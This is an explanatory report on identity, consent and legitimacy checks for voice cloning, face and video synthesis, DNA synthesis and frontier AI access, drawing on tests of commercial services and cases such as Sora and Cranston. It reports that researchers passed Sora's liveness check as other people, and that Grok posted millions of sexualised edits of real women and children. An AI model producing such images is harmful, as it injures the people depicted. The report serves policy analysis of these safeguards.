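# Consent and identity checks on access to voice cloning, face synthesis, DNA synthesis and frontier AI models

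## What a gate checks and where gates are used

Some companies sell synthetic speech in a particular person's voice, video of a particular person's face, DNA made to order, or access to frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Ordinary customers want these services, but the same services would also help someone who means harm. Providers can limit misuse with a gate, which is any check a user must pass before receiving the service. Gates range from a ticked box to a review of a company's staff and security record. Providers use them because a request alone seldom shows whether filling it will do harm.

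The same request can come from a legitimate user or from someone who intends harm. A user uploads a minute of speech and asks a voice-cloning service to read a script in that voice. The speaker may be a narrator who has agreed, or a young man whom a fraudster plans to impersonate in a call to the man's grandmother. Another user supplies a photograph of a doctor and asks for a video in which she talks to the camera. The doctor may be making a film for her patients, or someone may be using her face without her knowledge to advertise a remedy. A laboratory orders a gene from a dangerous bacterium. Vaccine researchers need such genes, but someone building a weapon might want them too. A programmer asks a model to show that attackers could exploit a flaw in some server software. Hired testers do this to persuade the owner to fix the flaw, while intruders do it to break in.

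In each case, an honest request and a harmful one can be identical. The US Department of Health and Human Services allowed for this in its *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* (2009). Under that guidance, a sequence of concern (a DNA or RNA sequence that contributes to the danger of a pathogen or toxin) is a reason to ask the customer more questions, but does not by itself make the order suspect. Matching orders against a list of regulated organisms is also a rough method. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (2025), written after workshops with DNA suppliers, researchers and officials, reports that many sequences unique to those organisms are harmless and some hazardous sequences come from elsewhere.

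Computer security has the same difficulty. The skills used to find a flaw and repair it can also be used to find a flaw and attack it, and Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives this as the reason the company's generally available Claude models block most cyber work. The blocking is done by safety classifiers, which are models that read requests or answers and stop those in forbidden categories. They also stop honest users. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton, a security practitioner, describes running into such a block. He registered with Anthropic, which approved him for dual-use security work a few days later, once it knew more about him.

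### Four questions and the checks that answer them

A provider can check consent (has the person being copied agreed?), identity (who is the user?), purpose (is the stated reason credible?) and conduct (what does the user do once admitted?). Most gates check only some of these, and a satisfactory answer on one is weak evidence about the others.

The simplest check is an attestation, in which the user states, often by ticking a box, that they have permission or a legitimate purpose, and the provider does not verify it. For example, a voice-cloning customer ticks a box to confirm a right to the voice and then uploads the recording. The consumer organisation Consumer Reports found that several voice-cloning companies relied on little more than this. A fraudster can easily tick the box, but it probably deters some people who did not know they needed permission, and it lets the provider cite a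 broken promise when it closes an account. Much stricter gates also use attestations. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires an organisation that wants the model's help with offensive testing to prove its identity, but the organisation attests to its own background checks on staff and its own controls on outbound network traffic.

Consent verification checks that the person behind the voice or face has agreed to the copy. A service might display a sentence, have the speaker read it aloud, and compare the reading with the uploaded sample. The comparison is weak evidence of consent if the reading is itself a recording, so a provider may add a liveness check, which tests that a real person is present at the camera or microphone and that the signal is not a recording or synthetic copy. A pass is evidence that the speaker took part, but it does not establish who the customer is or what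 the customer will later make the cloned voice say.

Identity verification checks that users are the people or organisations they say they are, usually through an official document and a live selfie, or through business records. An individual who applies to Anthropic's programme needs a physical passport, driving licence or identity card, not a photocopy, and may have to take a live selfie; a company adds its legal name, address and registration number. In other industries, "verify" means much less. For an ordinary DNA order, EBRC accepts an automated email confirmation or a check that the shipping address fits the institution, because large suppliers handle too many orders for anything slower. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of feasible controls on AI models in use, likewise separates authenticated accounts with traceable requests from full know-your-customer (KYC) rules. KYC is the duty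 or practice, taken from banking, of identifying customers, judging their risk and monitoring their later conduct. With only a login, a provider can link requests to an account but may still know little about the person who holds it.

In a legitimacy check, the provider judges whether an identified customer has a credible reason and suitable facilities for what they request. For instance, when a DNA order contains a sequence of concern, the supplier asks about the customer's work and institution. EBRC advises the supplier to decline the order if it cannot confirm the answers. The HHS draft listed warning signs for suppliers, such as a customer who has no connection to the life sciences or who asks for misleading labels on the parcel. It treated the lack of an institution as grounds for further questions and did not recommend automatic refusal.

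A legitimacy check can demand a lot of evidence. Anthropic requires an in-house team of offensive testers to give its leader's name and its approximate headcount, document the organisation's security programme, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. The team must also provide professional certificates, public research or a redacted test report. This evidence covers standing and past work, so the provider has to infer present intent. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark for how models refuse dangerous biological requests, recommends wider access for verified scientists but lists the difficulty of verifying intent, shared credentials and uneven oversight between institutions among the obstacles. DNA synthesis customers send evidence that varies a good deal in quality and detail, and in 2025 EBRC was still calling for an agreed scale to match the proof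 a supplier should ask for to the danger of the sequence.

Monitoring begins after a user is admitted. A provider might keep an approved security tester's requests, notice that some fall outside the approved work, and withdraw access. Anthropic requires data retention in its programme, with an exemption for some organisations, and reserves the right to narrow or end access at any time. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes malicious operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas that included cyber operations, fraud and biological misuse. The operators were already using Claude when the company acted. A single answer may reveal little, and Anthropic argues in its safety roadmap that stopping coordinated espionage can require investigators to look for patterns across many users.

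Model providers can observe far more of how their product is used than DNA suppliers can, but by default they may keep the records for a much shorter time. A hosted model runs on computers that the provider or its cloud partner controls, so one or the other can observe every request. A DNA supplier cannot observe its product after shipping it and has only its own records. The HHS draft recommended keeping those records for at least eight years, the limitation period for the crime of possessing biological agents without a reasonable justification. *Beyond Training* gives 30 days as OpenAI's default for abuse-monitoring logs and 90 days as the standard on Google's Vertex AI platform.

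### Where the checks come from

Banks worked out most of this first. The Federal Reserve and other regulators explain in joint guidance that the rule requiring every bank to have a customer identification programme is based on Section 326 of the USA PATRIOT Act, the American anti-terrorism law of 2001. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, a bank generally collects a name, date of birth, address and identification number before opening an individual's account. It then checks documents or independent sources until it has a "reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer is, and compares the name with government lists of suspected terrorists. It must also have procedures for refusing or closing an account when the checks fail.

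That rule deals with identity. The Basel Committee, an international body of bank supervisors, set out the wider idea of KYC in *Customer due diligence for banks* (2001), after a survey found gaps in many countries' KYC policies. The Committee wanted banks to decide which customers they would accept, examine riskier accounts more closely, and watch accounts for suspicious activity. This scheme covers identity, purpose and conduct but not consent to being copied, so voice and face services have had to look elsewhere for their methods.

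Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose extending know-your-customer (KYC) rules to the cloud companies that rent out computing power for training large AI models. They cite the $1.3 billion fine that the US Treasury imposed on TD Bank in 2024 as a sign of how strictly a government can enforce such rules. Other fields have mostly not adopted enforcement on that scale. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) found no binding verification regime for either DNA synthesis or model access as of September 2026.

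DNA suppliers began with voluntary checks. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, introduced its own in 2009, and HHS published draft guidance that November. The draft gave suppliers responsibility for knowing who they were selling to and whether the product was hazardous. For orders of double-stranded DNA at least 200 base pairs long, the supplier would check the customer, then the DNA sequence. If either raised concern, the supplier would ask about the intended use, then consult the government if doubts remained. HHS amended the text after public comment, and Tucker's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double Stranded DNA* dates the final version to 13 October 2010.

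The US government has since begun to require these checks. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) traces this shift alongside similar efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. The Chinese news report *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) describes the latest step, a policy of 5 November 2026 that requires federally funded researchers to buy from approved suppliers, which must verify customers and screen orders.

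Gates on AI models grew out of a long-running debate among developers about which models and code to release and which to withhold. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) argued that this choice was too narrow, because a model is a tool as well as a piece of information. A developer can keep the model on its own servers and let people use it remotely, in limited ways, without giving them a copy. His early example was OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which approved users reached through a web page or a programming interface. He also compared this approach to DNA synthesis laboratories screening their orders.

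Shevlane argued that a developer cannot take back information after releasing it, and the first recipients can pass it on. The developer also usually cannot publish just enough for good uses. For example, Microsoft researchers released a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. It produced nothing unless users found substitute code, which gave them the complete chatbot. Access through a server lets the developer require a login, watch for violations and withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous. But rules about who may use a model, and for what, hold only if users cannot escape them by modifying or reproducing the model. Shevlane therefore paired "use controls" with controls on modification and reproduction, and preferred cloud services to software that runs on the customer's machine.

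*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises an earlier account in which releases range from fully closed systems, through staged release and hosted access, to downloadable weights and full openness. An obvious objection to tighter control is that it gives AI companies power over who may use an important technology. Shevlane answered that developers could hand access decisions to outside bodies, or governments could regulate them. *MAIAM* proposes that regulators administer the access tiers themselves. In existing programmes, the developer still makes most of the decisions, although Anthropic reviews applications for its highest cyber tier together with the US government.

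### The four domains compared

The table describes typical arrangements. Individual providers ask for more or less, particularly for voices and faces.

| Domain | What the provider withholds | Whom it checks | Proof it asks for | Who enforces the gate | Supply outside the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned voices | Speech in a particular person's voice | The speaker, and sometimes the user | A ticked box, or a consent phrase that the speaker reads aloud | Mainly the provider, through its terms of service | Downloadable voice models |
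| Synthetic faces | Images or video of a particular person | The person shown, and sometimes the user | A ticked box, or a live recording of that person | Mainly the provider, through its terms of service | Downloadable face-swapping and video models |
| Made-to-order DNA | Synthetic DNA, above all sequences of concern | The customer and the customer's institution | Name, affiliation and contact details; for a sequence of concern, evidence of a legitimate purpose | The supplier; for federally funded US research, also the government | Suppliers that do not screen; benchtop synthesisers already in laboratories |
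| Frontier AI models | Help with high-risk work such as exploit testing | The user or the user's organisation | Photo ID and perhaps a selfie, business records, evidence of relevant work | The developer, sometimes with a cloud platform | Open-weight models; resellers |

Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run the model without the developer's involvement. A reseller passes on access to a model, often without the provider's permission. A user refused by one provider can turn to either, and this movement of blocked misuse to another provider, tool, place or time is called displacement. The American DNA screening policy of November 2026 also leaves gaps. It excludes benchtop machines already in use, 王 reports, and *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the non-profit security organisation Nuclear Threat Initiative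 (NTI), calls on Congress to cover buyers without federal money.

The main structural difference between the domains is whom the gate protects. Voice and face gates protect a third party, the person being copied. The customer and the provider both want the sale to go ahead, while that person is absent from the transaction and may not know about it. Checking the customer's passport does not protect the third party, because an identified customer can still copy somebody without permission. The provider needs to know whether the person being copied has consented, and it can often find out by having them speak or appear on camera.

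Gates on DNA synthesis and frontier AI models protect the public from the customer. Nobody can consent on behalf of everyone whom a pathogen or a cyberattack might reach, so the provider has to judge the customer by identity, institution, stated purpose and later conduct. That judgement is harder to automate than a comparison of two voice recordings, and reasonable reviewers may disagree about it. Voice cloning can also harm the public, even when the consent check works. For example, an actor can license his voice to a company that then uses it to defraud other people. To protect them as well, a voice provider needs to know who its customer is and what the customer does with the voice.

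## Voice cloning: checking that the speaker agreed

A voice clone starts from a recording of someone talking, called the sample. The customer uploads the sample, and a speech model trained on many other voices extracts the speaker's distinctive features, such as pitch, accent and rhythm. The service stores the result as a saved voice. The customer can then type any script and have the model read it aloud in that voice.

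Cloning a voice takes only a short recording. OpenAI asks for at least five seconds of actual speech and accepts up to a minute. The security company McAfee says a full clone needs about three seconds, according to Axios' *Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers* (2026). Anyone who has posted a video of themselves talking has probably published that much. A recording of someone is therefore not evidence that they gave permission, and a provider that cares about permission has to ask for separate evidence.

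### What each kind of check can show

A ticked box records only the customer's word, whereas a live recording also involves the speaker. The service refuses uploaded files and has the customer record the sample on the spot. If the sound really comes from a person at the microphone, the recording shows that the speaker was there. It does not show whether the speaker understood its purpose, because people can read a few lines aloud without knowing that their voice will be cloned.

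A spoken consent statement, which software matches to the voice sample, is meant to close that gap. Its value as evidence depends on the wording. Microsoft has speakers give their first and last names, acknowledge that their recordings will be used to make a synthetic version of their voice, and name the company that will use it. OpenAI's fixed phrase, published in 16 languages, has speakers declare that they own the voice and agree to OpenAI making a model of it. It names neither the speaker nor the customer, and the customer may reuse one consent recording for several attempts at cloning the same actor's voice. The Microsoft recording would therefore be better evidence in a dispute over who had permission.

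A fixed phrase also doesn't tie the recording to a particular request. *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025), from Hugging Face, a company that hosts downloadable AI models, describes a design that generates a new consent sentence for every session. The voice company ElevenLabs uses newly generated text too, in a check it calls Voice CAPTCHA. According to ElevenLabs' *Strengthening and protecting elections* (2026), the user reads a new script aloud in real time and software compares the reading with the uploaded sample. A match is evidence that the user and the speaker are the same person, so the check suits people who want to clone their own voice. A producer who has a narrator's permission would need the narrator to do the reading, and someone who has lost their speech to illness and wants to recreate their voice from old recordings could not pass without some other arrangement.

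Some providers add human review. ElevenLabs lets customers share a voice in its public library only if it is a professional clone that a person has verified, according to ElevenLabs' *Can I share an AI-generated voice in the Voice Library?*. A reviewer may notice things the software does not test for, such as a well-known actor's voice in a stranger's account. But reviewers cannot reliably tell a real recording from a synthetic one by ear. Senator Maggie Hassan's letters to voice companies, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress, cite a 2025 study by Barrington, Cooper and Farid, who found that people are "poorly equipped" to detect cloned voices.

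A provider can also limit cloning to customers it has approved. OpenAI does this for voices made from recordings, and customers have to go through its sales team. The provider then has a known business it can hold to a contract and far fewer accounts to monitor. Approving a customer is not evidence that a particular speaker agreed, so OpenAI also requires the spoken statement.

### The Consumer Reports assessment

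In March 2025 Consumer Reports published *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, which compares these checks in popular products from Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. The researchers used existing audio of a Consumer Reports employee to try to clone the voice with each product, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025). The table lists what each company required at the time and the prices NBC Miami reported.

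| Product | Check on consent | Details needed for an account | Price of a custom clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descript | The speaker reads and records a consent statement | Name, email address or both | Free |
| ElevenLabs | Ticked box or similar attestation | More than a name and email address | $5 |
| Lovo | Ticked box or similar attestation | Name, email address or both | Free |
| PlayHT | Ticked box or similar attestation | Name, email address or both | Free |
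| Resemble AI | The first clone needs audio recorded in real time | More than a name and email address | $1 |
| Speechify | Ticked box or similar attestation | Name, email address or both | Free |

Consumer Reports concluded that the four companies relying on attestation had failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) reports that the researchers could "easily create" a clone with those products from publicly accessible audio. Neither of the two stronger checks could reliably establish that a live, consenting speaker had supplied the audio, although the researchers did not find the clone they obtained from Resemble AI "compelling". News reports therefore differ on how many products had weak safeguards. NBC added Resemble AI to the four, counting five products with safeguards that were easy to get past, and called Descript's check "somewhat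 effective".

The account details a provider collects determine what it can do after a complaint. Three of the four attestation products (Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify) asked only for a name and an email address, both of which a user can invent. If a customer had cloned a stranger's voice and used it for fraud, the company could have closed the account but might have had little to give the police, whereas even a one-dollar charge may leave a payment record.

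Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’* summarises ElevenLabs' response to Consumer Reports. The company said it was adding signed metadata to its audio, and that it already had customer screening, Voice CAPTCHA, and a block on the voices of hundreds of public figures. Despite having Voice CAPTCHA, it let the researchers through on an attestation, probably because it offers more than one grade of clone. On its safety page, ElevenLabs requires "technological verification" for its Professional Voice Cloning tool, and it also offers "instant" clones. The metadata does not address the finding either, since it labels audio that the service has already made.

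Resemble AI told NBC News that it had "robust safeguards" against deepfakes and impersonation. Speechify did not answer Consumer Reports' questions, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026).

The assessment was small and shows only what a user with someone else's recording could do on each service that spring. It did not measure how many users did so. Two earlier tests had similar results. In 2024 the news outlet Proof examined eight cloning platforms and found that most made "little or no attempt" to ensure consent, according to Hassan's letters. Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested cloning tools with politicians' voices that year. OPB's *It's quick and easy to clone famous politicians' voices, despite safeguards* (2024) reports that Speechify and PlayHT had the fewest guardrails in that test, and that every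 clip the researchers heard from the two sounded plausible.

### What providers require in 2026

Speechify has the best-documented record since then. The Consumer Federation of America, an association of consumer groups, tested Speechify's products for a complaint to state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Law students at UCLA prepared the complaint, which is dated 27 July 2026. The testers opened free and paid accounts with only an email address, then cloned the voices of one private person and one public figure who had given no licence. Speechify Studio, the company's voiceover product, asked them to tick a box, type a name and have the speaker read a script, but it did not check that the recording matched the script.

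The testers then had the voices read out the scripts of known scams, including a grandchild's plea for bail money and a demand from a supposed tax official. They also had a clone of Joe Biden repeat a message from a 2024 robocall that had led to prosecution. No filter stopped them from doing either. An advocate wrote the complaint to persuade regulators, and its reading of the law is open to dispute. But its account of the tests is specific, and its finding about the ticked box agrees with what Consumer Reports had found sixteen months earlier.

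By September 2026 Speechify had changed its rules for software developers who create voices through its programming interface. Developers had previously supplied a full name and an email address. Speechify's *Migrating voice cloning consent* describes the new procedure, in which the developer requests a consent phrase and submits a recording of the speaker reading it. Speechify rejects the request if the speaker misreads the phrase, if the voice is not the one being cloned, or if the recording contains too little speech. The interface has therefore moved from attestation to consent verification, which only Descript used in the 2025 comparison. However, the faults that the consumer federation found were in Studio, and the new procedure applies to the programming interface, so ordinary Studio customers may not face the same test.

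ElevenLabs describes more layers of safeguards than any other company in the Consumer Reports assessment. It screens uploaded samples against a list of "No Go Voices", which includes officials, candidates and celebrities, and it revises the list as elections approach. Automated systems check for scams and other forbidden content, sometimes before the service produces the audio. The company can trace a recording to the account that made it, and it has begun adding a watermark developed by Google DeepMind. Voice CAPTCHA is also among these safeguards, but the company's elections statement does not specify which kinds of clone require it.

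These safeguards protect some people better than others. A block on famous voices would stop a crude attempt to clone a president's voice, but it would not protect a young man whose voice is cloned for a grandparent scam, because his voice is not on the blocked list. The consent check at upload and the filter on scam scripts are more useful to him, but Consumer Reports found that the consent check only required users to attest that they had consent.

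In April 2026 Hassan asked ElevenLabs how many attempts at non-consensual cloning it had detected, how many of those it had caught before the clone existed, and what share of attempts on No Go Voices it blocked in real time. She also sent letters to Lovo, Speechify and VEED. ElevenLabs told Axios that it had "a comprehensive set of safeguards", including the block on public figures and both automated and human reviews. The other three did not immediately respond. Without the kind of figures Hassan requested, outsiders cannot tell how often a company's safeguards work.

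The large laboratories began more cautiously. Biometric Update, reporting on the March 2025 assessment, noted that Microsoft and OpenAI had so far withheld their voice tools from wider release for fear of misuse. OpenAI now lets eligible customers clone voices from recordings, up to 20 per organisation. Cloning fails if the speaker departs from the consent phrase or if the sample comes from a different speaker. xAI lets only enterprise customers create voices through its programming interface, and only the team that made a custom voice can use it.

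OpenAI has opened a different service to all customers of its programming interface. Customers describe a voice in words, such as a warm adult voice with an unhurried delivery, and the model invents one. OpenAI tells them not to ask for an imitation of a named person and does not allow children's voices. It does not ask for a consent recording, which is reasonable because an invented voice belongs to nobody. An invented voice can still do harm. Hassan's letters describe scammers who use AI-generated voices to pose as staff of banks, utilities and government agencies. The victim does not know what the bank's employee should sound like, so the scammer does not need to clone anyone and would never face a consent check.

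### Which tools fraudsters use

The best-known case in which the cloning tool was identified is the Biden robocall of January 2024. Before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of residents received a call in which a clone of Biden's voice told them not to vote. ElevenLabs banned the account behind the audio, according to Fortune's *AI firm ElevenLabs bans account for Biden audio deepfake* (2024). The political consultant responsible later faced criminal charges and a $6 million fine. The safeguards of the time did not prevent the clone, and ElevenLabs acted only after the call had gone out. The case was unusually easy to investigate because the same message reached thousands of phones and imitated the president.

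Most reported frauds, including several described in Hassan's letters, leave much less evidence. In 2019 a manager at a British energy company wired more than $240,000 abroad on instructions from a clone of his boss's voice, and in 2020 a bank manager in Hong Kong authorised $35 million in transfers after a call from a cloned client's voice. A New York man went to prison for his part in taking about $20,000 from three New Hampshire families who believed their relatives were in trouble. The letters name no cloning tool in any of these cases.

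In the family cases, even the use of AI is uncertain. The New Hampshire victims said the callers had used AI to mimic a relative's voice, and one described hearing a son "full of terror". They may well be right, but grandparent scams are older than voice cloning, as NBC points out, and a frightened parent on a bad line might mistake a human actor for their child. If people cannot reliably detect clones, their reports are a poor way to count cloning scams. The same caution applies to a 2023 McAfee survey of 7,000 people, cited by IT Brew, in which a quarter said they had experienced an AI voice scam or knew someone who had.

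The official loss figures do not help much with this question. Axios reports an FBI total of $893 million for AI-related scams in 2025, which is not limited to voice scams. The consumer federation cites an FTC figure of $3.5 billion in reported losses to impostor scams that year, which includes frauds committed without AI. Neither figure is broken down by tool. NBC found little research on how often audio scams use AI, and estimating which services the scammers use would take a further step.

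A phone call is also hard to trace to the tool that cloned the voice. An investigator needs a recording, which the victim of an unexpected call seldom has. With one, the investigator could use ElevenLabs' public classifier to check whether the audio came from ElevenLabs. A negative result would not rule out other services or voice models that anyone can download.

There is some evidence of a separate criminal market. Recorded Future (2023), a threat intelligence company, reported that criminals were selling their own cloning tools on the messaging service Telegram and offering cloning as a service. The report is more than three years old, and it shows that this supply existed but does not measure its share of the fraud. The published evidence does not show whether most cloned-voice fraud uses commercial services with weak checks or avoids commercial services altogether.

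### The case for stronger checks and the main objection

Consumer Reports wants voice-cloning companies to use a technical mechanism to confirm that the speaker consented and to learn who their customers are, measures it calls a "starting point". It has also taken the matter to the FTC. Its *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down* describes a petition asking the agency to use its existing power over unfair and deceptive practices to investigate companies whose products facilitate voice-cloning scams.

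The Consumer Federation of America bases its case on the FTC's three-part test for an unfair practice. The practice must cause substantial injury, the people injured must have no reasonable way to avoid it, and benefits to consumers or competition must not outweigh it. The second part fits voice cloning closely, because the person being copied takes no part in the transaction. On the third part, the federation argues that stronger verification is available and affordable, so providers give up little by using it. It also argues that a script prompt that accepts any speech is deceptive, because it leads people to believe in a protection that does not exist. A British campaign, Save Our Voices Now, wants to go further by placing the legal burden of proving consent on the AI developer. Lawmakers have addressed consent for faces and voices together in US bills on likeness and a Chinese consent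 rule.

A fee is no substitute for a consent or identity check. The cheapest Speechify plan that includes cloning was advertised at $19 a month, according to the federation's complaint, while the average reported scam loss among Americans aged 60 and over was more than $38,000 in 2025. A fee that small would hardly deter a fraudster. Requiring the speaker to take part would add work for each new victim, and requiring a verified name would expose the fraudster to arrest.

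The main objection to consent checks is that fraudsters will switch to tools without them. Free, downloadable voice models do not check for consent when run privately, and criminals have sold cloning tools to one another since at least 2023. Hassan's letters cite a 2025 finding by the security company NCC Group that people with limited skill and money could clone voices even in real time. On this view, requiring a consent statement inconveniences audiobook producers while the fraud continues with other software. Callum Hood, CCDH's head of research, said after the 2024 tests that the weakness of some tools makes all of them more vulnerable. He was speaking of commercial services, and his point supports holding every provider to the same standard. It also suggests that the standard will achieve little while fraudsters can use software that no provider controls.

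Consumer Reports answers that imperfect safeguards are better than none. That is right if a fair number of the people who misuse commercial services would give up when refused, or would end up with a worse clone. Someone who wants to humiliate a former partner may not be willing to install and run a model, but an organised fraud group can pay a specialist to do it. The objection is therefore strongest for organised groups. If they account for most of the money lost, stronger consent checks could prevent a good deal of casual abuse and still barely reduce total fraud losses.

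## Face and video synthesis: permission to use a likeness

A face is easier to obtain than a voice. Someone who has never posted a recording of their voice may still appear on an employer's website or in a friend's holiday photographs, and a video model can animate a single picture. As with voices, having the source material is not evidence of permission to use it. In the seven months its video app Sora existed, OpenAI tried asking for that permission through both a live recording and a tick-box. Elon Musk's company xAI, by contrast, let people use its chatbot Grok to edit photographs of strangers, and its first restriction after a public outcry was to charge for the feature.

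### One user's cameo

OpenAI launched Sora by invitation on 30 September 2025. Users typed a description and received a ten-second clip with sound, which they could share in a feed. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025), they could also start from a photo, but only if it had no people in it. To put a real person in a video, they needed a "cameo", a digital copy of the person's face and voice that the person had recorded in the app. OpenAI later renamed cameos "characters".

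Platformer's *OpenAI launches a social network* reports that Sora users who wanted to let friends use their likeness in videos recited a series of numbers to the camera and moved their heads as the app instructed. This worked as a liveness check, since an old video of the user was unlikely to contain the right numbers and movements. *OpenAI's Sora Underscores the Growing Threat of Deepfakes* (Ostrovsky, 2025) explains that the app used the same scan to generate videos of users and to authenticate their consent.

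A person who makes an OpenAI cameo consents by creating it and choosing who may use it. She does not read out a declaration, as speakers do for cloned voices at Microsoft and OpenAI. OpenAI's *Characters* lists four settings: only herself, people she approves, mutual followers, or everyone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, opened his likeness to everyone without knowing what strangers would have him do in their videos. PetaPixel's *People Are Making AI Videos of Sam Altman Stealing Content* (2025) reports that users made videos of him stealing graphics processors.

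OpenAI also gave users some control over content. The woman can write instructions for her cameo, such as that it must never appear in violent or political videos. She can also turn on a strict mode for users she does not follow. It limits changes to her appearance, keeps her out of embarrassing scenes, and holds features such as her religion and gender presentation broadly constant. Software has to interpret these rules for each new request, so they are less dependable than the list of people allowed to use the cameo.

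When a friend uses a person's cameo in Sora, the app notifies that person. In *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), OpenAI promised that she could see every video containing her likeness, including other people's unpublished drafts, and delete any of them. She could also revoke a friend's access at any time. Most voice-cloning services don't offer speakers these controls, since a speaker who has read a consent phrase for a customer usually has no account and cannot see what the customer produces. Revoking access to a cameo only prevents new videos, and deleting a video does not remove copies that people have already saved. OpenAI reduced that risk by blocking downloads of drafts and watermarking published videos.

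These rights all belong to whoever made the recording. Ostrovsky reports that Reality Defender, a deepfake detection company, passed Sora's check as other people within 24 hours. OpenAI replied that the researchers had built "a sophisticated deepfake system" and that it was continually strengthening Sora against such misuse. The test does not show how often ordinary users did the same. But if an impostor makes the cameo, the impostor gets the notifications and the power to delete, and the person whose face it is may never hear of the videos.

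### Bryan Cranston and the people who never opted in

The actor Bryan Cranston complained about a different failure. Soon after the launch, Sora users generated videos with his face and voice without his consent. The videos did not use a cameo of him, so nobody had to deceive the liveness check.

In its *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), OpenAI said it would block videos of real people who had not consented through the cameo feature, and would not generate public figures from text descriptions. But it had trained the model partly on publicly available material, so the model had probably learned what well-known actors look and sound like. A service that relies on opt-in consent therefore needs a second control, besides the consent check, to recognise and block likenesses of everyone who has not opted in.

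The second control is harder to build. The software can admit a consenting user by comparing a face with a recording the user has just made, but to exclude everyone else it has to detect that an actor in a generated scene resembles a real person, perhaps one the prompt did not name. A provider can keep a list of famous faces, much like ElevenLabs' list of blocked voices. Private citizens would not be on it, but they are probably safer from this particular failure because a model is unlikely to be able to reproduce their faces without a photograph.

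At launch, OpenAI published some results from running thousands of adversarial prompts, written to provoke forbidden output, through Sora's safety system. For sexual content that used a person's likeness, the system stopped 98.4 percent of the unsafe videos and correctly allowed 97.6 percent of the harmless ones. Those are good figures for a filter, but 16 in every thousand unsafe videos would still get through. The system card gives no rate for the failure Cranston reported, in which a real person appears in a video of any kind without having opted in.

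Cranston took the matter to SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, which issued a joint statement with him, OpenAI and talent agents (SAG-AFTRA, 2025). In it, OpenAI expressed regret for "unintentional generations" and said it had strengthened its guardrails and would respond quickly to complaints, but the statement gives no measure of the improvement. The union's president called the resolution positive, and for Cranston it probably was. People noticed the videos because he was famous, and his representatives could get OpenAI to negotiate. Someone without fame or representation would have had to rely on the app's reporting button.

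The dead cannot record a cameo to give consent, and OpenAI instead allows their likenesses to be used until somebody objects. After users made what the company called "disrespectful depictions" of Martin Luther King Jr., it said that estates and authorised representatives could ask it not to use a likeness. Fortune (2025) noted that OpenAI had not made clear who would count as a historical figure, or whether each family would have to apply separately.

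### Photographs of other people

When Sora launched, OpenAI restricted uploads of photographs that showed realistic people. In *Creating with Sora safely*, posted on 23 March 2026, the company said it was now letting users make videos from photos of family and friends. Users had to attest that the people in the photo consented and that they themselves had the right to upload it. Sora thus had two ways to make a video of a real person, and they required very different evidence of consent.

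| | Character (formerly cameo) | Uploaded photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of consent | The person's own recording, with a liveness check | The user's attestation |
| Who decides which users may make videos | The person shown | The user who uploads the photo |
| View of drafts, and power to delete them | The person shown has both | OpenAI's post promises neither to the person shown |
| Limits on content | Extra guardrails, and an optional strict mode | Tighter guardrails than for characters, and tighter still for children and people who look young |
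| Watermark | On published videos | Always, once the user shares the video |

The change makes sense because a grandfather who wants to animate an old family photograph cannot ask everybody in it to install an app and recite numbers. Some may be infants, and others may have died. The attestation let him go ahead, and OpenAI tried to make up for the weaker evidence by limiting what he could produce.

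That exchange is sensible for the worst material. If the filters reliably block nudity generated from an uploaded photo, a false attestation does not get the user a nude image. The exchange works less well where the harm depends on context. A video of a colleague apparently drunk at her desk might pass the filters, but she could lose her job over it. Under the character feature, she could have found the draft and deleted it. With an uploaded photo, she might first learn of the video from her employer, and her main protection would then be the watermark, if her employer noticed and understood it.

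There was little time to see how the policy worked, because OpenAI announced the end of Sora on 24 March, the day after the post. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* says the app and website closed on 26 April 2026 and gives 24 September as the closing date for the API. OpenAI did not attribute the closure to the consent problems. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that the company wanted to narrow its focus and that Sora used a lot of computing power. The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* has since reported plans to bring it back.

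### Grok and the limit to paying users

Users of Musk's social network X can post a request for Grok's public account to alter a photograph, and Grok posts the result publicly. In late December 2025, large numbers of users began asking it to show real women and children undressed, in bikinis or in sexual poses. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) used data from an analytics company to count the images Grok's account posted. It posted 311,762 in the nine days before 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. In the next nine days it posted more than 4.4 million, about 14 times as many.

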